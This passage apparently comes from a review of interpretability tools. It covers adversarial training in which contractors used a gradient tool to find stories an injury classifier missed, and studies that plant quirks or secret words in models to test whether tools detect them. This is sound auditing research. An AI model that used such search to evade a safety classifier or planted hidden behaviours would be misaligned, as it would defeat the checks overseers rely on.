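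Defenders of the tools often say the tools are meant to suggest explanations, and that choosing between explanations is a separate job. The researchers tested this defence on the four cases that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published. In one, a model kept repeating a wrong answer after its own reasoning had reached the right one, because it had memorised the wrong answer in training. Two older Claude models, given only a description of the behaviour, named the published cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case. Four cases are a small sample, and people choose cases to publish partly because the explanation makes sense, but a suggestion is still less useful if the user would have thought of it anyway.

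### Helping people search for failures

A tool can also help people find failures faster without explaining them, and its users can then change the input as much as they like. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using a classifier that read a short piece of fiction and judged whether a character was injured in the last sentence. Paid contractors tried to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier would miss.

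The researchers gave some of the contractors a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients, which were the most likely to affect the injury score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that lowered the score most. The contractor still had to make sure that the text described an injury, because no program could reliably judge that.

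| Classifier | Minutes per failure without the tool | Minutes per failure with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After adversarial training | 44 | 26 |

The tool cut the time by 35% for the first classifier and 41% for the second. These savings were on failures that nobody planted, and they came from combining a plain gradient with a search, both much simpler than an activation oracle. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two features, so the list of replacements may account for most of the savings.

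The times also showed that adversarial training had doubled the work needed to find a failure. The ordinary test set did not show this difference, because with cautious settings both classifiers let through 2 of its 2,447 injuries.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Activation oracles sometimes revealed a planted secret word but did not help with natural behaviour, probably because the planted word was easier to spot. If a model's activations keep suggesting "moon" in a conversation that never mentions the moon, the word stands out. In the randomNum case, the cause was in the prompt, among hundreds of other words. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that narrow training on one behaviour leaves such out-of-place content in the activations, and that natural behaviour usually doesn't.

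In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk using seven methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Six methods added the quirk to a finished model. The seventh worked it into the data for a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unintended habit would arise.

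The researchers then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a refinement of the logit lens. How well a tool revealed a quirk varied greatly with the planting method, and also with the quirk and the model. No planting method consistently made quirks easiest to find, but the more realistic seventh method often made them harder to find. Quirks were usually much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

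These models have only about a billion parameters and their quirks are trivial, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a leading model. Still, the result shows that a high score on one set of planted flaws is only weak evidence that a tool can find natural ones. A tool that fails on easy planted flaws has a more serious problem, unless its users handled it badly, as Haiku did with text completion.

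Planted flaws can also be harder to guess than natural ones. Nobody would guess that a fork in an image makes a network classify it as a cicada, because the researchers picked the pair at random. Natural errors tend to have causes that make sense afterwards, such as grass in pictures of cows or misleading parameter names, and a good guesser can often find them without a tool. Because uplift depends on how well the user would have done alone, a benchmark built on arbitrary pairs can make a tool look more useful than it would be in practice, even if the planted flaws are no easier to detect.
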